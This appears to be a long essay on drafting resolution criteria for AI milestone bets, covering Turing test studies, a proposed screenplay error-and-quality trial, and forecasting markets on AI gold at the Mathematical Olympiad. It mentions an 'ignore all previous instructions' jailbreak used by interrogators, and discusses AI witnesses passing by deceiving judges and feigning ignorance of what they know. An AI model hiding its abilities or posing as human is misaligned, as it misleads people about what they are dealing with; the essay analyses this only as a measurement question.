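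Experts might do better than ordinary judges, because some questions work much better than others. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre or used a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few people tried either. Most made small talk, and questions about human experiences or the weather were among the least effective. A commenter on the forum post *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* tried the online version and asked both witnesses how many words were in the question. Only the human got it right, even though the AI claimed to have recounted. That was a single game against an unknown model, and such weaknesses tend not to last.

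Knowing about AI in general seems to help less. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use predicted accuracy, but they didn't recruit any experts. The Finnish judges relied heavily on language, especially slang and colloquial forms, and were wrong more often than right when they did. Questions that probed a model's technical limits seemed to work better, though there were only 24.

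The strongest evidence that the choice of judge matters comes from Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues' *Beyond pass or fail* (2026). They point out that judges can fail either because the text contains no clue to its source or because the judges miss the clues it does contain. To separate these causes, they collected written answers to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding. Judges saw one human and one AI answer to the same story and had to tell them apart.

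People did only slightly better than chance against GPT-5, and worse than they did against GPT-4. GPT-5 was a far better judge than people were. A simple statistical model using features such as typos, punctuation and length identified the source about 93% of the time, so GPT-5's answers contained plenty of clues that people mostly missed. These were single written answers rather than conversations, and a model playing a persona might leave fewer clues. Still, the same machine could pass with unaided human judges and fail with judges who use software, so criteria should specify whether judges may use AI.

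*The Diligent Turing Test* argues that judges should have whatever knowledge and tools make them better at detection, since a child would be a worse judge than an adult. This makes sense for testing whether a machine is truly indistinguishable from a person, but less sense if the worry is fraud, where the relevant judge is an ordinary person who isn't expecting a machine. Turing's preference for non-experts is closer to the fraud case.

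Somebody also has to run the expert version. On *AGI When?*, a Manifold prediction market about a high-quality test of this kind, one trader doubted that any were planned. Another replied that the Kurzweil–Kapor bet at least seems to guarantee one in 2029, but argued that Kurzweil should lose under the bet's literal terms because nobody will train an AI to lie well enough. Jones and Bergen's results count against that argument, since prompting was enough for an AI to keep up the pretence for 15 minutes. Two hours with a determined expert is much harder, though, and a developer might refuse to let its model take part.

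### Feigned ignorance

If a machine fails a Turing test because it knows too much, Kapor wins by the letter of the Kurzweil–Kapor rules. The Manifold trader who thought Kurzweil should lose by the letter recalled a suggestion that such a win would go against the spirit of the bet, because the machine would have given itself away only by being obviously smarter than a person. The trader disagreed, because Kapor had written specifically about how hard it is to imitate a human, which takes more than intelligence.

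Either way, a machine has to hide some of its abilities to pass. One of the most accurate reasons Jones and Bergen's interrogators gave for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something an AI would know. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and Bergen says the models won by making humanlike mistakes rather than by showing what they knew. Ng (2026) notes in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that programs in an earlier contest gained from imitating typing errors, and he proposes testing machines on real work instead.

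Jones and Bergen answer that tricks alone can't explain a pass, because in a three-party test the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. This is a good answer to the charge that the test is easy, but it doesn't show that the test measures intelligence. They themselves suggest that it measures humanlikeness. Most directly, it measures whether a machine fits the judges' expectations of people. Those expectations will change as people meet more machines, so a system that passes in 2026 might fail under the same rules in 2030.

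*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes some people who deny that language models have passed as human in conversation, and others who agree that they have but disagree about whether that makes them intelligent. A bet can settle only whether the models have passed. It helps to write down which dispute the bettors care about, because better criteria for conversation won't resolve an argument about thinking.

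Some researchers would drop imitation altogether. "The next Turing tests", an article by José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues in *Science* in August 2026, argues that the Turing test still shapes how people think about AGI, years after researchers largely gave it up as a formal benchmark. The article proposes three other standpoints, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from Cambridge. They are whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role ("diversity"), whether working with it makes people more capable or more dependent ("partnership"), and whether its use benefits society overall ("systemicity").

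These are better questions for a school or health service deciding whether to adopt a system, but they are much harder to resolve. "Partnership" could become a trial in which some pupils study with an AI tutor for a year and then sit an exam without it, alongside pupils who had no tutor. To resolve "beneficial to society overall", the clairvoyant would need to know who counts and over how many years. None of the three replaces the imitation test for someone who wants to know whether a stranger online could be a machine, because that depends on the machine's skill at deception, including feigning ignorance.

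### Results so far

| Version of the test | Result so far | Verdict under its own rule |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's three-player game with the man-and-woman baseline, no time limit (Temtsin and colleagues) | 97% of interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo; 43% identified the man | Failed |
| Reading, 2014: five-minute chats, 30% mark | Goostman fooled 10 of 30 judges | Passed, by a mark that Turing never set |
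| Human or Not?: two-minute chats, one party at a time | Bots fooled 40% of players | No pass mark |
| Turing Hotel: three-minute group chats in rooms of four, with 17 people and 19 models taking part (Di Maio and colleagues) | Participants sometimes took models for people | No pass mark |
| Five minutes, person against machine (Jones and Bergen) | With a persona, GPT-4.5 scored 73% and LLaMa 56%; with the short prompt, 36% and 38% | Passed with a persona; mixed without |
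| Fifteen minutes, person against machine (Jones and Bergen) | GPT-5 scored 59% and LLaMa 56%, both with a persona | Passed |
| Finnish, no time limit (Segersven and Henttonen) | 17 of 36 judges were right about ChatGPT 5.2 | Passed, in a small sample |
| Kurzweil–Kapor: two-hour interviews, three judges, three foils | None | **Never run** |
| Long, informed and adversarial: at least two hours, expert judges and foils | None | **Never run** |

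## Worked example: writing a screenplay without errors

Unlike the Turing test, the milestone "write a screenplay without errors" has no classic form to start from, so testers have to write the criteria from scratch. "Error" is undefined, and a script with no errors could still be too dull to film. People who talk about AI screenplays usually care about quality as well, which is why Marcus and Brundage's bet specifies "Oscar-caliber" ones. It makes sense to test errors and quality separately, because they need different readers and pass marks.

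### What counts as an error

Screenplays have strict format conventions. *Beyond Direct Generation* (Lei, Zong and colleagues, 2025) explains that a script tells its story through scene headings, short action lines and dialogue, and describes only what an audience could see or hear. "He was consumed by regret" breaks this last convention. In the paper's improved version, the man stares at a cracked photograph with his jaw tight. But professionals break the convention too, so it is safer to count only mistakes that would confuse a film crew, such as a speech under the wrong character's name.

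*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) offers an exact definition for contradictions in the plot. A statement in a story is a continuity error if the story's other statements imply that it is false. For example, Dr Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his leg in another. Each statement makes the other an error, so the criteria should count a contradictory pair once. The fuller version of the definition also draws on what readers know about the world. If a character has breakfast in London at nine and lunch in Sydney at noon the same day, readers need to know how long the flight takes to recognize the contradiction.

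*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts consistency errors into five categories and 19 subtypes. Some of these would work well in a bet. If Captain Richardson becomes Captain Robinson four paragraphs later, almost everyone will call it a mistake. Counting others as errors would penalise ordinary storytelling. One of the paper's sample errors is a very shy girl who suddenly addresses her whole class with confidence, which could be the turning point of a school drama. Another is a solemn funeral at which someone slips on a banana peel. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell an error from a deliberate surprise.

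A workable rule is to count a contradiction as an error only if nothing in the finished script explains it and a reasonable reader would think the writer had made a mistake. The witnesses in *Rashomon* give incompatible accounts of the same killing, but this isn't an error, because witnesses can lie. Clichés, flat dialogue and convenient coincidences are weak writing rather than errors, so they belong in the quality test.

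| Type | Counts as an error | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A speech under the wrong name; a new location with no scene heading | An unusual layout that the script uses consistently |
| Language | A misspelt word in an action line | Slang or bad grammar in dialogue |
| Continuity | A dead character who turns up alive without explanation | Lies, bluffs, dreams and questions left open |
| Fact | A smartphone in Victorian London | The same phone in a time-travel story |

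### Why zero errors is a poor pass mark

The arithmetic is the same as for bug-free code. If each page has an independent 1% chance of containing an error, a 110-page script has about a 33% chance of being clean (0.99^110). To produce a clean script 90% of the time, a writer could make errors on only about one page in 1,000. One clean script is therefore weak evidence of a writer's skill, and an excellent writer could fail the test because of a single typo.

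Professional work contains errors too. The film database IMDb lists goofs on its film pages, though many come from the shoot and not the script. Good estimates of how often professional writers make mistakes are hard to find. Ahuja and colleagues ran an AI plot-hole detector on two sets of human-written stories, and it flagged 14% of the first set and 31% of the second. Some of these were probably false alarms, because AI detectors in the study wrongly flagged bluffing characters and fairy-tale magic as errors, and the researchers had used the first set as their examples of stories without plot holes.

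AI models may already be good at avoiding contradictions. Li and colleagues' automatic checker found an average of 0.09 errors per story in stories of about 9,000 words by GPT-5, a 2025 model. The checker catches about 55% of planted errors, so the true number may be nearly twice as high. At that higher rate, if errors grow in proportion to length, GPT-5 would make about 0.4 errors in a feature screenplay of roughly 20,000 words, and about two scripts in three would be free of contradictions. This estimate is rough because the stories were prose and natural errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

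It is better to set the error limit with a human baseline than with a fixed allowance, such as five errors per script, which would be a guess without knowing how many errors professionals make. The same readers check scripts by the machine and by professionals, without knowing which are which, and the machine passes if its error rate is about as low as the professionals'. This makes the exact definition of an error less important, because a strict reader will be strict with both groups. But the scripts should be at the same stage, because a published shooting script has usually had many drafts and many people looking for mistakes.

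### Estimating the errors that readers miss

Readers miss a lot of errors. Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories and paid two professional web novelists $1 per story to find them. The novelists found an average of 139 each (the paper's text gives 171). They finished all 200 stories in two days, so careful readers would find more, but not all. Ahuja and colleagues asked nine English students whether short stories contained a plot hole, and the students were right 76% of the time. They mostly erred by overlooking details, even though the stories in that benchmark averaged only 731 words.

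Two independent readers make it possible to estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose Anna finds 12 errors in a script, Ben finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Ben found 6 of Anna's 12, which suggests that he catches about half of all errors. If his 10 are half of the total, the script has about 20. In general:

estimated total = (Anna's errors × Ben's errors) ÷ shared errors = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

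Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. Ecologists use the same method to count fish by catching, marking and releasing some, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The estimate assumes that a reader is no more likely to catch an error the other reader caught than one the other reader missed. This usually fails because some errors are easier to see than others. Suppose a script has 10 obvious errors, which each reader catches 90% of the time, and 30 subtle ones, which each catches 10% of the time. On average, each reader will find 12 errors, including 8.4 that the other also finds, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then gives 12 × 12 ÷ 8.4, or about 17 errors, when the script has 40.

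Error types did differ in this way for Li and colleagues' novelists, who caught 24% of the planted errors in characterisation but only 7% in factual detail. If both novelists had the average catch rate for each category and were independent within it, they would both catch about 24 of the same errors, and the formula would give a total of about 800 instead of 1,000. Estimating each type separately and adding the results corrects for differences between types, but errors of the same type also vary in difficulty.

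Other failures push the estimate up. If Anna concentrates on dates and Ben on spelling, they will share few errors, and the script will look worse than it is. False alarms have the same effect because a mistaken complaint is usually on only one list. Somebody should remove them before calculating the estimate. When the numbers are small, a standard correction is to add one to each of the three counts and subtract one from the result. This gives 19.4 in the example, and it still works when the readers share no errors.

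Because the criterion compares two groups of scripts, a bias that affects both equally does little harm. But if the machine's errors were subtler than people's, readers would miss more of them and the machine would look better than it is. To check for this, the organiser could plant a few subtle errors in both groups and see how many the readers catch.

### What "Oscar-caliber" could mean

An AI isn't eligible for an Oscar, which rules out the obvious measure. In May 2026 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) made human authorship a condition in the writing categories, and the Academy may ask film-makers about their use of AI. Under the previous year's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*, AI tools would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination.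 Someone who had bet in 2025 that an AI would win best original screenplay would therefore have been left with no honest way to win, however good AI became. The Academy seems unlikely to reverse this soon, since Euronews (2026) quotes its president as promising "always" to put human authorship at the centre of eligibility.

A nomination under the new rules wouldn't show that AI had no part in the script, either. Binns and Thomas (2026) point out that the Academy hasn't banned AI altogether and has left voters to judge how far people directed the creative work. Awards are also a noisy measure of writing, because voters see the finished film, with its actors and music, as well as its publicity campaign. The word "caliber" in Marcus and Brundage's task avoids the eligibility problem, but their judges still have to decide what it means.

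A more direct test is to have people read AI scripts alongside produced or nominated ones without knowing who wrote them. But people in the film business will recognise nominated scripts. Using unproduced scripts by nominated writers solves this, although some may have gone unproduced because they weren't very good.

Readers may guess who wrote a text even if they have never seen it before. Read Max's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* argues that people guess which text is human from its style and then prefer that one, so a preference test may really measure their guesses. Some evidence suggests that beliefs about the author matter. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports a Villanova University study in which readers gave the highest ratings to AI stories they believed a person had written. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable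 effect of author labels, but it had only about 250 readers in three groups and could easily have missed a modest one. Hiding the names is easy, so a test should do it anyway. It should also ask readers to guess the source after they have chosen, to show whether they could tell.

Studios pay professional readers to assess scripts, and a test could use such readers too. Lei and colleagues had more than 20 professional screenwriters score television scenes blind, and their AI system's scenes reached 82.7% of the human score. If the human scenes averaged 80 out of 100, the AI scenes averaged about 66, and that gap might separate a scene worth filming from one that needs a rewrite. The AI also received an outline, character profiles and the story so far, so the test covered writing scenes but not plotting a whole film.

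Public votes are cheap to run but easy to distort. In *The Results of the NFS AI vs. Human Screenwriting Challenge*, Hellerman describes a contest between ten pages he wrote and ten that two professionals produced with AI. About 500 people voted in each poll. Hellerman's script won, but more people guessed that it was the AI's than guessed correctly. His opponents had rewritten the AI's pages, so the contest didn't test AI alone. Some of the accounts that responded also looked like bots.

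SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors* reports a much larger vote, in which 54% of more than 86,000 people preferred the AI passages in a newspaper quiz. With so many votes, chance can't explain the result, but the quiz had only five pairs of passages. mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, objects that an AI had also picked the human passages, that some of these weren't especially good, and that readers of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of them at once.

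Sales show what people will pay for, which can differ from what they admire. The Conversation's *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated a story lower when told an AI had written it, yet spent as much money and time on it. For a screenplay, sales are even less informative because a buyer also considers the budget, the likely stars and the writer's name.

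### Blind comparisons of AI and professional writing

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) contains the most informative comparison. Three AI models and writers from leading American creative-writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Readers then chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which. In one condition, the models had only instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on an author's complete works. The table shows how often readers thought the AI passage was better written.

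| Readers | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | about 27% | 58% |
| 516 college-educated general readers | about 57% | 70% |

The paper mainly reports odds ratios, which make the gaps look bigger. Its ratio of 5.42 for general readers and fine-tuned AI is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers prefer the AI passage 70% of the time, these odds are 7 to 3 and 3 to 7, which gives a ratio of about 5.4. The figures in the middle column come from reversing this calculation. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper, reports a wider gap for the trained writers, who preferred human passages 82.7% of the time before the AI was fine-tuned and AI passages 62% of the time afterward.

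Whether AI wrote as well as professionals therefore depended on who was reading and on whether the AI had trained on the author's books. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) modelled the preferences of 101 readers across five collections of stories and found a similar split. Non-experts mostly valued readability and rich language, while experts looked more at how a theme develops and how varied the rhetoric is. Trained writers also agreed with each other more than general readers did in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, agreement about the quality of the unadapted AI's passages was 0.41 among the writers and 0.08 among the general readers. A panel of screenwriters should therefore judge whether a script is "Oscar-caliber", while ordinary viewers should judge questions about popular appeal.

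General readers have favoured AI in other tests of short fiction. In the Villanova study, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, and the AI stories got higher ratings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. With only three stories on each side, the result may reflect those particular stories as much as AI's writing ability. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports a similar outcome in August 2025, when the fantasy author Mark Lawrence asked visitors to his blog to rate eight stories of about 350 words, four by AI and four by established authors. In total, 964 people voted.

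Scripts have been harder for AI. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers compared 15 AI scripts for short dramas with human originals. They preferred the human script 47 times and the AI script 21 times, with 7 ties. One reader, a professional screenwriter, chose the AI script in 9 of her 15 pairs, while the other four chose it in only 12 of their 60. Two of the readers also co-wrote the paper, and agreement among the five was low, at about 0.2 on the same scale. The most common complaint about the AI scripts was the dialogue.

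None of these tests involved a feature-length script, and a 450-word passage can hardly test whether a model keeps track of subplots. Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested models from 2024, so their results probably understate what AI could do by late 2026. Fine-tuned AI can beat trained writers on a page of prose, but a separate test is needed to find out whether it can do the same over a 110-page screenplay.

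### An AI film and an imitation blogger

One forecasting question shows how hard it is to word such a test. In 2024, commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed a Manifold market by the blog's author, Scott Alexander, on whether AI could make a full "high-quality" film "to a prompt". One trader had bet heavily on "no" and was relying on Alexander to read those words strictly, so the bet depended on Alexander's judgement as well as on what AI could do. The trader took the words to mean that AI could make any film in any style, to the standard of a film studio, and thought a film whose characters' haircuts changed in every scene would fall far short.

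Another commenter pointed out that Metaculus had a looser question. It required AI to make all the sound and pictures, but people could supply the complete script and edit the result. A film with a human screenplay could therefore qualify on Metaculus but not on Manifold, so the Metaculus question doesn't test whether AI can write a screenplay.

The Manifold question *Will AI convincingly mimic Scott Alexander's writing* was much more detailed. It required a post of more than 3,000 words and at least 30 readers who knew Alexander's work. The AI had to pass any one of three tests before 2026, and somebody had to publish the results.

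In the first test, readers saw the AI post with up to four genuine ones and rated the chance that Alexander had written each. The AI post needed an average rating of 75% to pass. A perfect imitation would pass among four genuine posts, because sensible readers would give each post 80%, but it would fail alongside only one, because they would give each 50%.

The second test used the same mix of posts and required at least 60% of readers to miss the fake. Readers who guess at random will miss it 80% of the time if it appears with four genuine posts, but only 50% of the time if it appears with one. The organiser could therefore decide the result by choosing how many genuine posts to include, as with the foils in Metaculus' Turing test question.

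The third test showed readers pairs of posts, one genuine and one fake. It required that at least 60% of readers "cannot correctly identify" the AI post "in at least 30% of the pairs". This could mean that they get at least 30% of the pairs wrong. With ten pairs, a reader who is right 70% of the time has about a 62% chance of making at least three mistakes, so an AI that readers usually spot would probably pass. The wording could also mean that they get fewer than 30% right. Only about 5% of readers who guess would do that badly, so a perfect imitation would almost certainly fail.

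The question stood at 10% in July 2025. It would resolve "no" if nobody published a suitable test, so the 10% also reflected the chance that nobody would publish one. The question's author suggested that Alexander set aside unpublished drafts for comparison, which was a good way to keep readers from recognising published posts. Chakrabarty and colleagues' results don't settle the question, because they compared AI imitations with other people's imitations, whereas this test would compare AI imitations with Alexander's own writing.

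### A draft criterion

This draft applies the error table above and uses unpublished scripts for comparison.

> This question resolves yes if, by 31 December 2028, an organiser with no financial interest in the result publishes a trial in which an AI system passes both an error test and a quality test. Otherwise it resolves no. One AI system, with the same settings throughout, writes ten feature screenplays in English, each 90 to 120 pages long and based on a new one-paragraph premise from the organiser. The system may use any training data but not the internet, and may cost at most $1,000 per script. Nobody may edit its drafts or choose among them. Ten writers with at least one Oscar nomination for screenwriting each supply a complete, unpublished and unproduced script of the same length, and declare that they didn't use AI. The organiser removes the names and puts all 20 scripts in the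 same typeface. For the error test, two professional script editors separately list the errors of format, language, continuity and fact in every script. A third editor, who doesn't know the sources, removes false alarms and anything the writer could reasonably have intended. The organiser estimates the total for each type of error from the overlap between the two lists, using the correction for small numbers and pooling the ten scripts in each group. The AI's rate per page may be at most 1.25 times the human rate, both for continuity and fact combined and for format and language combined. For the quality test, the organiser pairs every AI script with every human script, which makes 100 pairs, and gives two pairs to each of 50 working screenwriters. They choose the better script in each pair, and only then guess which one is by AI. The AI must win at least 40 pairs. If a screenwriter recognises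 a script, another one judges that pair.

The two groups of errors have separate limits so that perfect spelling can't make up for plot holes. The 25% margin and the pass mark of 40 both allow for chance. If the 100 pairs were independent, an AI exactly as good as the nominees would win at least 40 of them 98% of the time, but at least 50 only 54% of the time. An AI whose scripts were better in only 30% of comparisons would reach 40 wins about 2% of the time. The pairs aren't fully independent, because each script appears in ten of them, so the risks of a wrong verdict are somewhat higher. At $150 per script read, the quality readings would cost $30,000.

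Several edge cases remain. If the nominees refuse to lend their scripts, the question would resolve "no" without anyone having tested an AI. If they lend only their weakest work, the AI could pass without being "Oscar-caliber". The organiser's premises might also be better or worse than the nominees' own ideas.

The third editor will sometimes have to guess whether an apparent error is deliberate. If an AI script leaves a murder unsolved, the editor can't ask whether that was intended, and may be more lenient with a script in a famous writer's style, even if it has no name on it. A system could also keep its error count low by writing simple stories with few characters and dates, though it would probably lose votes in the quality test.

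The hardest case is when the AI loses the quality test and most of the screenwriters correctly guessed which scripts it wrote. The screenwriters may have disliked those scripts because they sounded like AI, or recognised them as AI because they were worse. The draft resolves "no" in either case, but only the second explanation would mean that the scripts were worse.

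## Using an existing contest, exam or game as the test

For the screenplay trial, someone would have to recruit and pay ten Oscar nominees, three script editors and 50 screenwriters. Using an existing contest, exam or game avoids most of that work. A good contest has graders with no stake in AI, years of human scores and a fixed date. If its questions are new each year, a model finished before the contest can't have trained on them.

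However, the people who wrote the rules for these contests and exams had human entrants in mind, so they had no need to forbid sitting an exam a hundred times at once and submitting the best paper. The organisers also don't have to say whether a machine has passed, and they can change the contest or stop holding it. These problems have affected forecasts about a mathematics contest and a forecasting question that combines four older tests.

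### A forecast about Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students under 20. Contestants sit two 4.5-hour papers of three problems each and write proofs worth up to 7 points per problem. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* explains that gold medals go to roughly the top 8%. In 3 of the previous 10 years, four complete solutions were enough for gold, and in the others it took five. A moving threshold is fairer to students when the problems are unusually hard, but bettors don't know the exact pass mark until the contest is over.

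In 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers with different views of how AI would progress, looked for a prediction on which they disagreed. They settled on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) would win gold in it by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16% (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). They staked credibility instead of money. Because Yudkowsky thought gold at least twice as likely, a gold would count as about one bit of evidence in his favour. No gold would give Christiano only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits, so he would have to win seven or eight such bets to make up for losing one.

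Christiano first thought that gold by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate the same week after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. An advantage of borrowing a test with a long public record is that forecasters can check how hard it is.

Yudkowsky looked to the IMO Grand Challenge for conditions. The project aims to build an AI that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs a computer can check. Its rules kept the students' time limits, gave no partial credit and required the developers to release the system as open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called the last rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle" because a company could have the ability and keep the code private. His forecast was about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

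### The rules that the contest didn't supply

Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was a market on the disagreement, and would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. As models improved, traders began to argue about what the men would accept. One wanted to give the 2024 problems to a newer model that had never seen them. Another replied that this couldn't count, because the model wouldn't have existed before the 2024 contest. Christiano settled the point in the comments by saying he would judge only the 2025 contest.

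He later published much fuller rules. The AI could write formal or natural-language proofs, but if it used natural language, it had to submit one final proof per problem. It had 4.5 hours for each day's problems. The developer had to choose the software, hardware and settings beforehand, and couldn't hide failures by making 100 full attempts and reporting only the one that won gold. A single system could still split its computing among 100 parallel approaches and choose between their answers automatically.

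Christiano also had a rule for cases where a developer didn't report how long its system spent on a problem. Suppose a developer reports that its system solved problem 4 instantly and problem 5 in two hours, but gives no time for problem 6. Christiano would assume it spent equal time on the two harder problems, 5 and 6, for a total of four hours, and give full credit. If problem 5 took three hours, the same assumption gives a total of six hours, so problem 5 wouldn't count. The rule is somewhat arbitrary, but because he published it in advance, he didn't have to choose an assumption after he knew which side it would help.

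The remaining ambiguity was whether an AI could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of December. Christiano said he would have forecast about 10% instead of 8% if it could. Yudkowsky might have accepted a late attempt, and because either man's word was enough, he could have settled the market on a reading that Christiano didn't share. Christiano expected the market to resolve yes if Yudkowsky accepted a late attempt.

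### The results in 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their systems had solved the first five problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. According to Google DeepMind (2025), IMO coordinators graded its system's solutions by the same criteria as the students'. DeepMind's system worked in natural language and kept to the 4.5-hour limit. A year earlier, its system had needed two to three days to score 28 points.

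OpenAI didn't take part in the official grading. It chose three former IMO medallists, who graded its proofs independently and agreed on every score. Since neither company's system scored on problem 6, losing a single point on any other problem would have put either system below the gold threshold. OpenAI's claim to gold therefore depended on its chosen graders giving full marks to all five proofs, though it published the proofs for others to check.

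The event to which Christiano gave an 8% chance happened, but the one to which he gave 4%, an AI solving the hardest problem, didn't. Under a rule he had set in advance, based on each problem's position and subject, the hardest problem in 2025 was problem 6.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results too directly with the students'. He noted that a team of students would do much better if its leader gave them several days, let them work together, offered hints, submitted only the best answer, or quietly withdrew the team if it failed. DeepMind had given its model a collection of good solutions and some general tips on IMO problems, which seems fair, since students get far more coaching than that. Tao's point about silent withdrawal is harder to answer, because outsiders can't count failed attempts that companies never announced.

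A yearly contest can also make steady progress look sudden. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that DeepMind's result fulfilled the potential that models had already shown that spring on US Olympiad problems. A bettor who cares when an ability arrived needs a test that runs more than once a year.

### The same result, different verdicts

The market that relied on Christiano and Yudkowsky resolved yes. Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, with about $1 million in trading, resolved no. The question was whether any AI "gets a gold medal", and the named sources were the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize. The AIMO Prize, funded by the trading firm XTX Markets, is for models that their makers share publicly. OpenAI's and DeepMind's systems were private, so there was no reason for either source to declare a winner. The last trades put the chance of a yes at 0.1%.

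The Manifold market *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved no on 29 July. Its creator relied on tests by MathArena, a group that gives new contest problems to models. No publicly available model came close to gold in those tests. A trader objected that researchers had since got far better results from one of the tested models, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The creator replied that the researchers had given it hints and sampled one solution 20 times. He added that a prompt could get all six problems right by including the answers. To back up his decision, he offered to pay every yes bettor double their lost winnings if the same prompting method won gold or came close in 2026.

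He also suggested asking whether the AI would produce its solutions on 16 and 17 July. That would have kept out nearly all outside information about the answers without requiring a public release.

| Question | Proofs and time | Systems that could count | Who settles it | Outcome in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO Grand Challenge | Formal proofs; students' time limits | Open source before the contest | Its organisers | Not met |
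| Manifold, based on the two forecasters | Formal or natural language; 4.5 hours a day | Built before the contest | Either forecaster | Yes |
| Manifold, public access | Solutions that would win gold | Some outsiders could run it before the contest | The market's author | No |
| Polymarket | Not specified | Any AI that "gets a gold medal" | Grand Challenge and AIMO Prize | Traded at 99.9% no |

A fourth market was closer to what most people probably had in mind. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* allowed private systems and accepted formal or natural-language proofs, but it held the AI to the students' time limits and banned internet access. Reliable publications had to report the result within a month of the contest, which gave companies little time to tune a system on the published problems. Both companies' announcements fit those terms.

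The wording affected prices even before the contest. One trader noticed that the implied chance was about 30% on real-money markets and about 70% on Manifold, and another guessed that the real-money markets required an open-source system. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, for example, required that an AI "has won the gold medal" and relied on the Grand Challenge and XTX Markets for verification. A trader who read only the titles might have mistaken the 40-point gap for an arbitrage opportunity.

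### Perfect scores and a falling price

By 2026, AI clearly had the ability that all these questions were about. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote, solved all six problems, which only 7 of the 666 students did. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to return solutions within a time limit, without human help. The IMO organisers then graded the solutions. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits RedNote alone with the first perfect score, so a bet on which company would be first could also have ended in a dispute.

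Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four more models and reported 42 out of 42 for each. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that AI agents based on Claude did the grading, and that many news stories treated these scores as equal to the official ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also made one of the four models. The scores may well be right, but they shouldn't count toward a question that requires official grading.

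Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* had the same wording and sources as its 2025 question. Traders had put the chance of a yes at about 82%, but after the perfect scores it was only 15% to 22%. According to the market's commentary, the IMO admits only human students and no AI was an official entrant. The market was small, with about $10,000 in trades, so a few people could move the price. Still, the doubt was reasonable, because an AI can earn a gold-medal *score*, as the IMO's president confirmed DeepMind's had in 2025, but can't receive the medal.

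A drafter can avoid most of these problems by borrowing the contest's questions and marking scheme without relying on its prizes. For the next IMO, for example:

> This question resolves yes if an AI system's answers to the 2027 IMO problems meet the students' gold-medal cutoff. The system doesn't have to be eligible for a medal or available to the public. Before the first paper, its developer must announce the attempt and deposit the model, settings and prompts with an independent auditor. The system must hand in one natural-language proof per problem, within the students' time limits and without internet access or human help. If the IMO grades the answers, its marks are final. If it doesn't, three former IMO coordinators with no ties to the developer grade them, and the median mark counts. If there is no IMO in 2027, the same rules apply to the next one held before 2030. If there is none,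 the question closes without a yes or no.

Requiring an announcement keeps companies from withdrawing silently, but it also excludes those that prefer to keep their attempts secret. Given the 2026 scores, "gold" is too easy to be an interesting pass mark for the best systems. The same wording would work for a cheaper system, or for a contest that AI hasn't yet mastered.

### Four old tests in one question

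Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, asked Metaculus forecasters for the date of a single system that can do all four of the following:

- **Turing test:** reliably pass one "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize".
- **Winograd schemas:** score at least 90% on a robust set of these language puzzles.
- **SAT mathematics:** reach the 75th percentile of students on this US college admission exam, from images of the pages.
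- ***Montezuma's Revenge*:** learn this Atari game from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The system also has to be unified, meaning that it can, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or describe its progress in the game. This rules out a game-playing program attached to an unrelated chatbot.

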